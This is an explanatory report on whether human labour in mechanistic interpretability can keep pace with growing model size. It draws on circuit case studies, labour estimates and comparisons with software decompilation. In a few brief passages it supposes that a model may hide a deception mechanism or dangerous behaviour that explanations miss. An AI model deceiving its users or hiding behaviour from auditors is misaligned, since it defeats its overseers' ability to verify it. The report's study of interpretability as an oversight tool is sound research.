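# Can human-driven understanding of neural networks keep pace with model scale?

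## What would it mean for human understanding to keep pace with a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Developers design how a network trains, but they do not write the procedures it ends up using, so researchers have to work those out afterwards. Researchers have done the most detailed work by hand, on small models or parts of larger ones, while the largest language models have grown to hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) calls extending these manual techniques to such models "a monumental task". The size of the task depends on how much labour an explanation takes and how fast that labour grows with the model, and both depend on what counts as an explanation.

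### From neurons to circuits

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The weights make up most of the network's parameters. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer uses the outputs of earlier layers. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs are good. After that the parameters stay fixed, but the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with every input.

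InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from the mid-2010s, is a small example. The online journal Distill estimated that it has around 10,000 neurons, invited researchers to study them one by one, and judged that a group could get through them all. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how one of these neurons detects cars. Some neurons in earlier layers respond to wheels and others to car windows. The car neuron becomes active when wheels appear at the bottom of the patch of image it covers and windows appear at the top. Wheel, window and car are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. The features and the weights that link them form a circuit.

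The next layer is harder to understand because it spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than having a separate car neuron. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues generated images that excite this neuron strongly, to see whether the three shared some subtle resemblance. They found none. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. These neurons multiply an analyst's work, because two linked neurons with five meanings each have 25 possible links between meanings, and the analyst cannot consider those links one at a time.

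The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A feature can be a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons' activations, rather than a single neuron. A layer with *n* neurons has room for at most *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store many more features than it has neurons, with little confusion as long as features that share neurons, such as cars and dogs, rarely appear together. For large language models this remains a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, and polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons for every feature.

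A feature dictionary is an attempt to undo the mixing. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. It rewrites each list of activations *x* as a combination *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the dictionary's directions and *z* records how strongly each one is present. Training minimises

‖*x* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

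The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance. In the middle layers of a model, the dictionary is commonly four to eight times as long as the list it reconstructs, yet only a few dozen to a few hundred features are active on any one input. Many of these features have a single recognisable meaning.

The tool outputs directions without names, so a person or an automated system still has to work out what each one represents. The number of features also depends partly on the dictionary length that researchers choose. Barez and colleagues list several known failures, including duplicated features, features that split into narrower ones and dictionaries that change between training runs. Any estimate of labour based on a count of features is therefore imprecise.

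### Four standards of understanding

People mean quite different things when they say they understand a network. The least demanding is having a label for each part, or feature, that describes when it becomes active, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". Researchers routinely test a label by having an AI model use it to predict how active the feature will be on new text, and the label scores well if the predictions track the real activity. A good score doesn't show what the feature is for, because a feature can have a coherent meaning to a human reader and still play no causal role in what the model does next.

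An account of how parts interact requires further tests. A researcher can test whether a proposed circuit is necessary by disabling it and seeing whether the behaviour degrades, and whether it is sufficient by disrupting everything outside it and seeing whether the behaviour survives. Circuits rarely pass both tests while staying small. According to Barez and colleagues, they typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour. In an older and very demanding check, Olah and colleagues set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1 by hand, following their own theory of it, and obtained detectors that behaved much like the originals.

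*Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a method for language models that swaps some of the model's components for a more interpretable replacement, then graphs how features influence one another on a chosen prompt. Each graph explains one computation, so the work of understanding how parts interact grows with the number of prompts or behaviours people care about, as well as with the number of parts.

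*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. Barez and colleagues propose measuring this directly by taking the rate at which people correctly predict the model's behaviour with an explanation and subtracting the rate without it. Somebody could know every label in a dictionary and still score zero, because the labels might not improve their predictions. Most circuit methods also explain the choice of only a single token, roughly a word or part of one, whereas much of the behaviour that people want to predict unfolds over thousands of tokens.

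The hardest standard to meet is an assurance that nothing important was missed. It matters most for safety, where the claim is often a negative one, such as that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving its users. Failure to find a mechanism in the parts examined does not show that the model lacks one. Barez and colleagues recommend stating the limits of the search in the claim itself, such as that there is no deception circuit among the top tenth of parts by measured influence. Confident explanations of even tiny networks have turned out to be incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn the operations of mathematical groups. A 2024 study found that explanation incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both had left something out.

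Most records of human labour concern only labels. They include hours per neuron or feature, counts of genes with a curated function, labels from volunteers, and any figure for a frontier model that multiplies a number of features by minutes per feature. Hours per circuit concern interactions, as does matching decompilation, in which people rewrite a program's source code until it compiles to the same bytes as the original. A byte-for-byte match also provides some assurance because it leaves no instruction out, although a person can reproduce a function exactly without knowing its purpose. There is no such check for neural networks, and it is an open question whether explanations of them even have an objective right answer. Labour figures for networks therefore provide little information about prediction and at most a lower bound for assurance.

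### What "human-driven" covers

Human involvement falls on a scale. At one end, a person studies neurons and weights using only software that displays them. In much early work, researchers inspected neurons one by one and reported what they saw. Further along, people direct tools. They choose a behaviour, let an algorithm search for the circuit behind it, and then decide what the result means. At the far end, machines find the parts and write the explanations, and people audit them. Barez and colleagues sketch a version of this in which people set the scope, review the machine's priorities, examine a random sample of explanations (they suggest 5 percent as an example) along with any that automatic checks have flagged, and draw the conclusions.

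Auditing a machine's explanations is still "human-driven" in a weak sense, as long as a person's judgement can overturn them. It stops being human-driven once people accept explanations that nobody is in a position to reject. The amount that people themselves know can therefore vary widely within "human-driven" understanding. After a 5 percent audit, for example, people know the error rate of a large collection of explanations but have read few of them.

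### The labour equation

The hours of human work that a model requires follow from a short formula:

*H* = *N*[(1 − *a*)*h* + *a*·*c*]

Here *N* is the number of parts, *a* the share that machines explain, *h* the hours a person needs to explain one part by hand, and *c* the hours a person needs to check one machine explanation. The value of *a* is roughly the position on the scale of human involvement. Better tools can also lower *h* while people still do the explaining.

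Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a model has a million parts, and that each part takes a person an hour to understand by hand and three minutes (0.05 hours) to check. A person-year is 1,800 hours.

| Share explained by machines (*a*) | Human hours (*H*) | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 556 |
| 0.9 | 145,000 | 81 |
| 0.99 | 59,500 | 33 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 28 |

Automating nine tenths of the work cuts the labour about sevenfold. Automating the rest brings the total saving only to twentyfold, the ratio of *h* to *c*, which is the most that increasing *a* can achieve. The remaining labour is all checking, which auditors can reduce by sampling. If they read one explanation in twenty, the average *c* over all parts falls to nine seconds and the whole job to about 1.4 person-years. Sampling meets a lower standard, because the only evidence that an unread explanation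 is correct is the error rate in the sample.

The equation suits labels best. For interactions, *N* has to count circuits or links, and 10,000 neurons already form almost 50 million pairs.

### The condition for keeping pace

Suppose the labour needed to understand a model with *S* parameters grows as *S* to the power *b*, the scaling exponent. Doubling the model's size then doubles the labour if *b* = 1 and quadruples it if *b* = 2. The exponent combines growth in the number of parts with growth in the difficulty of understanding each one.

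The exponent *b* depends a good deal on what counts as a part. Doubling the width of every layer in a network roughly quadruples the weights between layers but only doubles the neurons, so *b* could be near one half for a neuron-by-neuron account. But *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the number of features in superposition may grow with a model's capacity, and that deeper and wider models have many more ways for components in different layers to combine. Both effects would increase *b*.

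*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* goes further and says that the complexity of potential circuits grows exponentially. If labour grew that way too, no fixed *b* would describe it and people would fall behind almost at once. But people can search the space of possible circuits without reading all of it. One method approximates the influence of every link in a model on a behaviour using two forward passes and one backward pass. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, makes a similar point about software. A reverse engineer can understand a program that accepts astronomically many inputs, because its code is a finite description of what it does with all of them. A network's parameters are also a finite description. People need to read only the circuits that the model uses, and how fast those grow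 with model size is an empirical question.

Repetition would lower *b*. Olah and colleagues found the same patterns recurring across circuits in InceptionV1, and some of the same low-level features in several other vision networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes interpretability as laborious work for human specialists and says that transferring knowledge between models could greatly speed it up. Transfer also matters because developers keep replacing their models. If little transfers, researchers have to start again with each release and finish before the next one. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that without common features across networks, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

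The condition for keeping pace follows directly. Let *L* be the hours people supply over the period in which a model is current, and *P* their productivity, the amount of explaining they get done per hour on a model of a given size. The supply is enough if *L* × *P* is at least some constant times *S* to the power *b*. In terms of growth,

growth in labour + growth in productivity ≥ *b* × growth in size

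Growth here has to be measured in logarithmic units, such as doublings, so that multiplications become sums. Suppose models quadruple in size over two years, which is two doublings, and the number of people interpreting them doubles. With *b* = 1, productivity must double as well. With *b* = 1.2, it must rise by 2 × 1.2 − 1 = 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.6, and with *b* = 0.8, by 0.6 doublings, or a factor of 1.5. Small differences in *b* compound, so over ten years at the same rates, productivity would have to rise 32-fold if *b* is 1, 128-fold if it is 1.2, and 8-fold if it is 0.8.

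Comparing these figures with the table shows how far automation can help. Going from hand work to full machine explanation raised productivity twentyfold, or 4.3 doublings. With *b* = 1, that covers somewhat less than nine years of growth if the workforce doubles every two years, and a little over four if it stays constant. This gain happens only once, so afterwards people keep pace only if checking keeps getting less laborious. The condition also concerns only the trend, so a field that has explained 1 percent of today's models can satisfy it indefinitely without ever explaining more than 1 percent.

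Estimating *b* requires records of labour on objects of very different sizes, and interpretability is too young to have many. Software reverse engineering and genome annotation have longer records. Reverse engineers start from a binary, a compiled program without its source code. Olah regards the parallel with networks as deep: the parameters correspond to the program and the activations to its memory, which an analyst must divide into variables and then name. Olah expects networks to be at least as hard to understand as a large, complicated program, and notes that people have often managed to understand very large programs eventually. Networks are probably harder than this comparison suggests, since programmers wrote the original code for other people to read, and most bytes of memory hold one thing, unlike a polysemantic neuron. Genomes evolved without an author or a source text, and their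 genes, like features, often have several roles. Expert curators have spent decades recording what those genes do, at a known pace and with a known number of staff, while sequencing machines kept producing more data to annotate.

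## How much human work has interpreting networks taken so far?

Interpretability researchers seldom publish the hours they spend, so any figure has to come from author lists, contribution statements, forum posts and a few rough estimates. The best-known estimate is for InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied neuron by neuron.

### Ten person-years on one image classifier

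In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, Daniel Filan (2020) proposed that developers examine the mechanisms inside an AI system before deploying it, and withhold it if they find something dangerous. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that this would cost too much. He said Olah's team had spent several years on one classifier and was perhaps getting close to understanding it. He estimated that human labour already made up more than 99 percent of the cost of an image classifier that people understand mechanistically.

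Shah first supposed that understanding a system would make it 100 times as expensive. When Filan questioned this, Shah replied that he had made the number up and that existing work suggested a much higher one. Training a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. People had probably spent around ten person-years on understanding one such classifier. At $250,000 per person-year, that work would cost $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much as the training.

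Shah then listed reasons the ratio could be too high. The $50 excludes the time of the researchers who train the classifier, but Shah expected computing to cost more than researchers for large systems, so counting their time would at most double the cost of training. Tuning, which means repeating the training to find good settings, might double it again. Collecting the data might multiply it by ten, though Shah was unsure how to count this. Ordinary code would also cost more to run than the efficient code assumed in the $50 estimate, but Shah expected developers of large systems to use efficient code. Applying the corrections for staff, tuning and data in full divides the ratio by 40, which still leaves understanding 1,250 times as expensive as training.

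A bigger problem is that the ratio compares different kinds of work. The $50 covers one run of a known procedure but not the years of research behind it, while the ten person-years include inventing the methods for studying neurons, which only has to be done once. Filan made this point, and Shah agreed that later efforts would cost less. The ten person-years are also Shah's guess rather than a count from records. The salary matters less, since halving it only halves the ratio.

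Ten person-years spread over the roughly 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1 comes to 1.8 hours per neuron. This is probably the closest thing to a measured value of *h*, the hours a person needs to explain one part by hand. The true value could be lower, because the team spent some of the time building tools and writing papers, or higher, because they had not explained every neuron.

The two also disagreed about how the difficulty of understanding a network grows with its size. Shah thought it would grow in proportion to size at best, if the network divided neatly into modules, and probably faster, because people would struggle to find the modules. Filan, who was working on ways to make networks modular, considered the question open, and pointed out that larger networks also take more compute to train. According to an early study of scaling in language models, a model's error falls as training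 compute to the power −0.05 and as parameter count to the power −0.08. Equating the two gives training compute that grows as parameter count to the power 0.08/0.05, or 1.6. Shah found this reasonable.

On that estimate, understanding gets cheaper relative to training whenever the scaling exponent *b* is below 1.6. With *b* = 1, a model a thousand times larger would cost 1,000 times as much to understand but about 63,000 times as much to train, so the ratio of understanding cost to training cost would fall from 50,000 to about 800. The lower ratio would help with budgeting more than with hiring, because the larger model would still need 10,000 person-years of interpretation.

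### Case studies in language models

When researchers moved on to language models, most stopped trying to explain whole networks and explained one behaviour at a time. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They focused on the model's 144 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

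"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output to trace how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each attention head, it replaced the signal the head sends directly to the output with the head's signal from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell. This identified a few heads that copy a name into the output. Repeating the procedure identified the heads that influence those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the copying heads output "Mary".

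Five people wrote the paper. They didn't report how many hours they spent, though they mention skipping some checks for lack of time. A project like this could have taken anywhere from several person-months to a few person-years.

The circuit on its own achieves 87 percent of the full model's performance, measured by how strongly it prefers the right name. But a smaller circuit the team tested, without the backup heads that take over when the main copying heads fail, came even closer to the full model. A high score therefore does not prove that a circuit is complete. In a harder test, the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case they found, the two differed by 87 percent of the model's original preference for the right name. They also left the model's neurons unexplained, although the model cannot do the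 task if the neurons in every layer after the first are disabled. Researchers still use the task as a test bed, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because each answer is a single word and easy to score.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and five colleagues, including Shah, took the same approach to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how the model, once it has identified the right answer to a multiple-choice question, picks the matching letter, A, B, C or D. Smaller models in the same family could not do this. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the correct letter 26 percent of the time, close to chance, compared with 68 percent for the full-size model.

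Finding the relevant components was fairly easy, even though Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 blocks of neurons. Their contributions to the output are added together, so the researchers could compute all 5,200 at once. Only 45 components supplied 80 percent of the total positive contribution to the right answer. When the researchers copied the activity of those 45 from one question into another, the model largely switched to the first question's answer.

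Working out what the components do was much harder. The team focused on a group of heads that attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output, and guessed that these heads track something like "the nth item in a list". When the researchers replaced the letters A to D with random letters, a simplified version of the heads based on this idea recovered only a third to a half of the performance at stake. They called the explanation partial and examined the earlier stages of the circuit only briefly.

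According to the paper's contribution statement, Tom Lieberum did most of the experiments, Matthew Rahtz helped with the analysis later on, and János Kramár rebuilt the software so that it could handle a large model. The others mainly gave advice and feedback. Neel Nanda, one of the advisers, described the work as "a many month manual slog" in a July 2023 forum post with the same title as the paper. Together these accounts suggest about one person-year of work, give or take a factor of two, or some 40 hours for each of the 45 components, most of which the team only sorted into categories.

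Nanda found this study mildly encouraging because the standard techniques kept working on a large model and the results seemed likely to be about as messy at every model size. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, cite the study's months of effort and partial result as a reason to doubt that anyone can understand large models this way. The study supports Nanda on the narrow question of whether the methods transfer, but it supports Hendrycks and Hiscott on the labor required, since a person-year of work produced an incomplete account of the last steps of a single skill.

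### A few hours per prompt

Anthropic's circuit tracing is the only one of these projects with a published figure for labour per explanation. When Anthropic released the work in March 2025, it said that understanding the circuits its method reveals took a few hours of human effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. The model studied was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial product.

The time-consuming part is reading a graph. *Circuit Tracing* describes an algorithm that removes about nine tenths of a graph's nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A researcher labels each important feature by reading examples of text that activate it, groups related features by hand and follows the main paths through the graph. The researcher then suppresses or swaps groups of features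 in the original model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. If "a few hours" means three, and a failure takes as long as a success, each useful explanation takes around 12 hours. Researchers may abandon failures sooner, so the true figure could be lower. These figures exclude the work of building the tools. The same 27 people wrote both papers, and before anyone could read a graph, they had to train a replacement model with up to 30 million features and design software for exploring it.

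The few hours spent on each of these graphs are not directly comparable with the person-year spent on Chinchilla, because Lieberum and colleagues wanted an account of how the model handles multiple-choice questions in general, whereas each graph covers a single token. At three hours per token, explaining a 1,000-token answer would take 3,000 hours, or 1.7 person-years, though much of the computation would presumably repeat from token to token, which would save some of that time. Anthropic has already produced graphs faster than its staff can read them. When it released the tools publicly, it included graphs it had not yet analysed and invited outsiders to look for interesting circuits in them.

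### Why a finished case study overstates coverage

Researchers sensibly choose to study behaviours they expect to be able to explain. Wang and colleagues picked their task partly because a simple procedure solves it. Lieberum and colleagues used only six topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well. Lindsey and colleagues say their published examples are a biased sample of successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. None of these studies gives a success rate for randomly chosen behaviours. The nearest figure is Anthropic's success rate of one in four prompts, but the researchers chose those prompts too.

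The explanations are also incomplete even for the parts of networks they cover. A commenter on an AI alignment forum later estimated that even the work on curve detectors, which Olah and colleagues rebuilt by hand, explained only about 50 percent of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The estimate is weak evidence because the commenter gave no calculation or reference for it.

The same commenter argued that half of the loss corresponds to well under a tenth of what training achieved, because early training reduces the loss quickly, while later refinements take far more computing for each further gain. If people understood every part of a network only this well, a version rebuilt from their explanations might perform like one that had received less than a tenth of the training. This conversion relies on general trends in how models improve, and nobody measured it on the curve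 detectors. Still, it shows why 50 percent of the loss, or 87 percent of the performance on a task, should not be read as the share of a mechanism that people understand.

The unexplained part may also matter more than its size suggests. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a short explanation keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, and that an AI system's dangerous behaviour is likely to be among those exceptions.

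Some published explanations turn out to be wrong or oversimplified. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an AI system's explanations with those from six human circuit analyses in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They say such analyses typically took several researchers substantial time. When the two disagreed, the humans were sometimes wrong. For example, earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as attending to the previous token, but on 150 samples of ordinary text, that token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. Checking and correcting such labels takes further work that isn't counted in the original project's hours.

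### Are larger networks harder to read?

The case studies provide little evidence on whether individual parts get harder to understand as networks grow, because each team studied different parts in its own way. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this directly in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by giving people the same task on nine image-recognition networks.

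The researchers had reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to interpret. A network with more neurons can represent fewer things with each one, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of humans. The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images.

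The researchers recruited more than 1,900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then chose which of two new images activates it more strongly. A unit is a neuron or a channel of neurons. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. The team chose 84 units at random from each network, showed every unit to 30 participants, and excluded people who failed simple attention checks. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units.

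When the examples were photographs, people scored around 80 percent on every network. Neither a larger network nor more training data helped, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. The 80 percent also overstates how interpretable the networks are, because the new images were the most and least activating ones available. Scores dropped sharply when the images were less extreme. The study's main strength is that units were selected at random, so nobody could pick ones that looked promising. Its weakness is that participants never had to put an explanation into words, so it measures how legible a unit is but not how long it takes to explain.

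The experiment cost at least $12,000, or about $16 per unit, which rules out testing whole networks in this way. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with software that judges how similar two images look. Let *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ be the example images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ the two new images, and *s*(*q*, *E*) the average similarity of an image to a set. The software's probability of choosing correctly is

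*p* = σ(α[(*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)) − (*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻))])

The expression in square brackets is large when the strongly activating image resembles the strong examples and the other image does not. The function σ turns the result into a probability, and α adjusts the software's confidence to match people's. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of images.

The scores agree closely with human results. Across the conditions of the earlier experiment, average human and machine scores had a correlation of 0.98. For single units the correlation was 0.80, close to the limit of about 0.82 that noise in the human data imposes on any measure. The researchers also used the software to predict which untested units people would find easiest and hardest, and results from 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

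They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and models that classify images more accurately tended to have less legible units. Units also became less legible within a single model as its accuracy improved during training. The researchers estimate that a human study of this size would have cost over a billion dollars, which agrees with $16 times 70 million. Replacing people in this way makes it cheap to measure how legible units are, but it produces only scores and doesn't help anyone understand the units better.

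### What the records can show about the scaling exponent

| Object of study | Parameters | People | Stated or inferred effort | What they covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 6.8 million | Olah's team | About 10 person-years (Shah's guess) | Much of the network, unfinished |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 5 authors | No hours published | One behaviour, 87 percent of performance |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 7 authors, one doing most experiments | "Many month", perhaps 1 person-year | Last steps of choosing an answer letter |
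| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published | 27 authors | A few hours per prompt, plus building the tools | Useful insight on about a quarter of prompts |
| Nine vision models | 6.8 to 89 million | Over 1,900 participants | Over 130,000 responses, at least $12,000 | Legibility of 767 units |

Fitting a curve to these figures would be misleading. Chinchilla has about 10,000 times as many parameters as InceptionV1 and took perhaps a tenth of the labour, which implies *b* = −0.25 and that the largest future models will need hardly any work. But the Chinchilla work explained only the last part of one skill, whereas the InceptionV1 work covered most of the network. The hours in the table also depend on how long researchers were willing to work before publishing, which has little to do with how much work a full explanation would need.

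Comparing the sizes of circuits avoids some of this trouble. In the six analyses that Haklay and colleagues collected, circuits in GPT-2 small have between 8 and 18 components, while one in LLaMA-7B, a model about 60 times larger, has 64. They count 18 heads for the name-completion task rather than 26, apparently because they leave out the eight backup heads. The count for the same task is 14 in the slightly larger Pythia-160M. So a single circuit may grow much more slowly than its model, although the tasks differ. Nobody has counted how many circuits a model has, and if that number rises in proportion to parameters, *b* could be 1 or more even if every circuit stays small.

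The vision studies give firmer evidence on whether each part becomes easier to understand in larger models, which must happen if labour is to grow more slowly than the number of parts. The parts did not become easier in these networks, and in the most accurate ones they became slightly harder. For labelling neurons, *b* is therefore probably at least as large as the rate at which neurons multiply, which is about one half when a network grows only in width. It is uncertain whether this carries over to features in language models, because the largest of the nine networks that people tested has fewer parameters than GPT-2 small, and features are meant to be easier to read than neurons.

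To measure *b* directly, the same people would need to explain the same behaviours, to the same standard, in models of several sizes, and record their hours. Wang and colleagues made a small start by looking briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next model up. They again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of those heads did not attend to the names, and the team did not investigate further.

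## How did the human effort of reverse engineering software grow with program size?

Reverse engineers have explained programs ranging from twenty lines of code to whole commercial games, a wide enough range to look for the scaling exponent *b*. However, few people logged their hours. Researchers have timed people on small programs, but for most large ones only start and finish dates are available.

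### What compilation removes

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions for the processor. Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) report in *Decomperson* that this translation usually destroys the structure of loops and conditions, complex data structures, variable names and function signatures (what a function takes in and returns). Software such as Ghidra can turn the instructions into C-like code, but it can't recover what the code is about.

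ReC98 is one developer's fan-funded project to reconstruct the source code of five Japanese shooting games from 1997 and 1998. Its *FAQ* shows how an accurate translation of code can tell a reader almost nothing. A literal translation of one fragment sets a variable named byte_2CEC2 to 40, and elsewhere checks whether it is above 32 before subtracting one from byte_25351. The developer worked out that the first variable is a countdown that starts when something hits the player, and the second is the number of bombs the player has left. So the fragment gives players eight frames after a hit in which using a bomb will save them.

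### How people read a binary

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues asked 16 reverse engineers to reopen a program they had recently analysed and repeat their steps while sharing their screens. The engineers typically began with an overview of what the program does. They then chose the functions most likely to matter and skimmed them for familiar patterns. For example, a request for a secure random number followed by several bit shifts suggests encryption. They formed hypotheses from these patterns and tested them by running the program or reading a passage closely. Someone who sees the C function strcpy, which copies text without checking its length, might suspect that a long input could overwrite memory, and would then check whether a user's input can reach that point. The answers raised new questions, so the engineers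 went back to skimming.

In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues timed 72 people as they worked out what input would make each of two programs, of 146 and 207 lines, print a success message. The web interface blurred everything except one basic block, a short run of instructions without branches, so the researchers could record how long each person looked at each block. The 33 experts took 92 minutes on average for both programs, and the 39 novices took 340. Part of this gap comes from the researchers' definition of experts, which included only people who finished within 172 minutes.

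Experts also read less code than novices. The programs had 155 blocks, of which 94 were on the path to the solution. The median expert never opened 24 of the blocks, while the median novice skipped 6. Experts dismissed 22 percent of blocks after a single visit, which usually lasted less than two seconds.

The number of instructions in a block correlated only weakly with the time people spent on it (0.29 to 0.37), and Mantovani and colleagues call instruction count "a very poor predictor". But the differences between blocks largely average out over a whole function. In the larger program, the nine functions needed for the solution took experts about 6 minutes each and novices about 21. Experts spent between 0.5 and 1.1 minutes per block on every function except one with a single block, and the longest function, with 16 blocks, was at the low end. Within this program, labour therefore grew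 roughly in proportion to size, so *b* was close to 1. However, a 207-line program is too small to show what happens when a function depends on hundreds of others.

### Matching as a measure of understanding

Participants could stop once they had the answer, so that experiment doesn't show how well they understood the rest of the program. Burk and colleagues set a stricter test, matching decompilation. They point out that the description "this function averages a list of integers" doesn't specify what happens when the list is empty, whereas source code does.

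Researchers built a web tool in which a person edits source code, compiles it and sees, usually within two seconds, which instructions still differ from the original program's. In November 2020 they used it for a 24-hour contest with 23 small programs in five languages. The programs ranged from 77 to 1,374 lines of assembly, the readable form of processor instructions. The tool recorded more than 35,000 submissions from 188 people, including 329 perfect matches, counting one per team for each program. Participants matched all but one of the programs, and 91 of the 159 people whose code compiled matched at least one.

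Contestants usually wrote an outline of every function first, then worked on one function at a time. The average edit changed five lines and improved the match by 1.5 percent. Existing decompilers didn't replace this work. Only 6 percent of attempts at C functions ended in a match that resembled a tool's output, and none did in the other languages.

Burk and colleagues published no average time per function, and their evidence on size is indirect. They assigned each program points for expected difficulty, based mainly on its size. The points correlated at 0.83 with lines of assembly but only 0.54 with the average solving time. Contestants could also skip programs they found hard, so the times probably leave out many of the people who would have been slowest.

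Labour figures for matching overstate the effort needed to understand a program's behaviour, because much of the recorded time went on getting the compiler to produce identical instructions. Successful contestants spent an average of 70 percent of their time reaching code that passed every test of the program's behaviour, and the other 30 percent getting the instructions to match. In Rust this last stage took 51 percent. On the one unsolved program, written in Go, the leading team's code passed all the tests, but two small differences in how it declared a data structure changed how the compiler used registers, the processor's small internal stores.

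### From small programs to whole games

Volunteers have held themselves to the same standard on commercial games, many of them from the Nintendo 64 console of the 1990s. Fans finished Super Mario 64 in 2019. Another group finished The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time two years later, and told VGC it had doubted whether it could ever match every function (*Zelda 64 has been fully decompiled*). The same group later finished Majora's Mask (Nintendo Life, 2024). Fans have also finished Banjo-Kazooie, whose repository dates from early 2021 but shows no activity until July 2022 (Catherine Lewis, *It's taken years, but Banjo-Kazooie fans have finally finished decompiling the code*). For comparison, the table also includes two projects by lone developers, one on the PC game Diablo and the other on the first game in the ReC98 series.

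| Game | People | Calendar time | Hours reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario 64 | Fan group | About 2 years, to 2019 | None |
| Ocarina of Time | Dozens | About 21 months, to November 2021 | None |
| Majora's Mask | Same group | 3 years 9 months, to December 2024 | None |
| Banjo-Kazooie | Fan group | Under 4 years, finished by December 2024 | None |
| Diablo | One | 4 to 12 months | Over 1,200 |
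| The Highly Responsive to Prayers (ReC98) | One | 8 years, to August 2022, the last 3 with funding | None |

The table has no column for program size because the news reports gave only percentages, not the total bytes of code or the number of functions. The progress script that the Zelda group published on GitHub does count bytes of code.

The reverse engineering of Diablo shows that calendar time is a poor measure of effort. The coder GalaxyHaxz spent over 1,200 hours, or two thirds of a person-year, on the project, called Devilution. Kotaku's *Coder Spends 1,200 Hours Piecing Together Diablo's Source* puts the work at four months, which would mean about 70 hours a week. PC Gamer's *A coder spent 1,200 hours reverse-engineering Diablo's source code* gives 6 to 12 months, which would mean as few as 23 hours a week. GalaxyHaxz also had unusual help. According to the project's description,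 the original developers had left behind names of files, functions and variables, as well as a debugging version of the game on the disc. A program of the same size without these clues would presumably take longer.

The labour that went into the group projects is uncertain by a factor of five. The law firm Holland & Knight (2022) wrote that the Ocarina of Time project took about 21 months. If 30 people worked on it for that long, they would have put in 7.6 person-years at an average of five hours a week, but only 1.5 at one hour a week.

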